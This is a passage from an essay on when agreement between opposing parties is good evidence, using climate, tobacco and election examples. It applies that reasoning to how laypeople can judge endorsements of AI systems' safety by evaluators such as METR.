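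This was a better test than the one in Arizona, because Muller's team had the skill to find a real error and published its data. Both sides used many of the same thermometers, so the agreement was not fully independent, but the team had checked the faults that sceptics complained about. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had catalogued badly placed weather stations, had promised to accept whatever the team found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results appeared he rejected them, objecting to the period the team had chosen and to the publicity it sought before peer review. Other critics said that Muller had never been a real sceptic.

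That last complaint is a general problem for surprising validators. A person's own side trusts him because he belongs to it, but once he endorses the other side's conclusion, his friends may decide that he never belonged. In March 2018, 35% of Republicans thought human activity caused global warming, down from 40% a year earlier, according to a Gallup poll that Benegal and Scruggs cite. Many things besides Muller's study affected that figure, but if the study persuaded many Republicans, the effect was not visible six years later.

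The people in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment read one Republican's correction without anyone explaining it away. In Arizona and in the climate dispute, people with large audiences explained away similar statements within days. Endorsement against interest probably has the most influence on people who haven't yet taken a side. That may help in the case of AI, since most people haven't taken a side on whether a particular system is safe.

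### When one opponent holds out

By the early 1950s, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies said in a joint newspaper advertisement that there was no proof that smoking was a cause. Ten years later the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report in which a committee of ten scientists concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The companies kept denying this or calling it unproven, although their internal papers show that some of their own scientists had accepted the link. Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, admitted in 1997 that smoking causes lung cancer, as part of a settlement with several states. In October 1999 Philip Morris, the largest, acknowledged on its website that there was an "overwhelming" scientific consensus.

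Anyone waiting for every party to agree about smoking would have waited at least 35 years after the Surgeon General's report. By the 1990s, smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

The public could learn almost nothing from the cigarette companies' refusal to admit that smoking causes cancer. Suppose a company would deny the link 99% of the time if smoking caused cancer, and always if it didn't. Its denial is only 1.01 times as likely if smoking doesn't cause cancer. An admission is very strong evidence, like the Soviet admission that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty. Liggett's admission that smoking causes cancer was a little weaker as evidence because the company got something for it in the settlement.

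With AI, the party that holds out is often instead a critic who won't accept that a system is safe, but the same reasoning applies. A group that wants to ban advanced AI would probably withhold agreement from safe and unsafe systems alike. If it refuses to endorse 95% of safe systems and 99% of unsafe ones, its refusal multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by only about 1.04. A flaw that other people could reproduce, however, would be real evidence, whoever published it.

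A layperson can learn something from a party's refusal to endorse a system if that party has endorsed others. Suppose an evaluator that has examined many systems endorses 80% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. It is then 4.5 times as likely to decline to endorse an unsafe system as a safe one. To use this evidence, the layperson has to know that the evaluator was willing to examine the system and got its usual access. If it got no access, the developer has to explain why.

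A rule that every opponent must sign gives each of them a veto, which it can use to demand something in return. Even willing parties would often fail to be unanimous. If each of five opponents would endorse a safe system 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would endorse it 59% of the time. With ten opponents, the chance of unanimity falls to 35%. If the public accepts at least nine signatures out of ten, the chance of enough signatures rises to 74%.

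Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make a related calculation for someone who asks several chatbots a yes-or-no question, and it applies equally well to human experts. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. But at least two advisers will disagree with the majority about 61% of the time, and all 20 will give the right answer only 12% of the time. A narrow majority is still less reliable than a wide one. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when they split eight to six.

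Sasahara and colleagues haven't tested how people react to such splits, but they cite an experiment in which a single dissenter among several AI advisers made people less likely to go along with the rest, while wider disagreement confused them. If people treat opponents the same way, one determined holdout can undo much of the effect of everyone else's agreement. The cigarette companies only had to keep the safety of smoking looking like an open question, not persuade the public that smoking was safe.

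The mathematics assumes that every adviser is equally good and nobody has a stake in the answer. A holdout that would lose money or power by agreeing deserves less weight than the mathematics gives it, and one with nothing to lose deserves more. A developer could misuse this rule to dismiss any honest critic as another tobacco company. Barry Marshall, who was right to hold out against the consensus on stomach ulcers, gave his opponents something they could check, whereas the tobacco companies kept asking for more research without saying what result would satisfy them.

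The Surgeon General let the cigarette companies influence who sat on his committee without giving them a veto over its conclusion. Before choosing the members, he sent a list of about 150 scientists to the interested organisations, including the companies' lobby, and let them strike off any name without giving a reason. He also excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The companies rejected the conclusion anyway, but they could not plausibly say that their enemies had written it. A government could let AI developers and their critics strike names from a list of evaluators in the same way, if enough qualified evaluators remained.

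### Facts a layperson can check

Several of Goldman's five sources of evidence require a novice to judge how good an expert is. It is easier to find out the circumstances in which the parties reached their agreement, and five facts do most of the work:

- **Who loses by the verdict?** The best endorsement comes from a party that has argued the opposite in public, or would profit if it were true. General dislike of the developer is not enough.
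- **Who paid?** Money from the side that benefits weakens an endorsement, while money from the side that loses strengthens it. Koch's donation made Berkeley Earth's result more believable.
- **Who had access?** The Arizona reviewers handled the paper ballots themselves. An AI evaluator may have seen the company's records, or only what any customer sees.
- **Who could publish?** If the developer could cut the report, readers should draw no comfort from what is missing.
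- **What exactly did they endorse?** The recount confirmed the number of votes but not that every voter was eligible. With AI the wording usually names a version, a date and one kind of danger.

When a report leaves one of these questions open, a reader should generally assume the less favourable answer, because a developer whose reviewer had full access and no restrictions would want people to know it. Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated decision-maker treats missing documents the same way, and a reader with no technical training can do so too if they know which five questions to ask.

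Laypeople also have to trust the sources that report these facts, such as the contract between METR and OpenAI. This is less of a problem for simple facts like who paid, because if a newspaper got them wrong, the people it accused would say so. Awkward facts often come from the party they embarrass, as when Cyber Ninjas published the names of its donors and METR listed the limits on its own investigation. Readers then only have to trust that the newspaper copied them correctly. They can also compare newspapers with opposing politics, provided they aren't both printing the same agency report.

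The answer doesn't work for everyone. A person who trusted only Donald Trump was told that the Arizona review had found in Trump's favour, and would have had to trust someone else to learn that it hadn't. Levy's point that trust spreads only from sources people already trust applies to facts about money and access as much as to facts about science. A defender of the argument can only hope that most people trust more than one source, and that some of those sources are honest about these facts.

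More people will also get these facts from chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether METR is independent of OpenAI gets the answer from a product of the company METR is checking. They could ask a rival's chatbot too, but both chatbots may have learned the answer from the same few articles.
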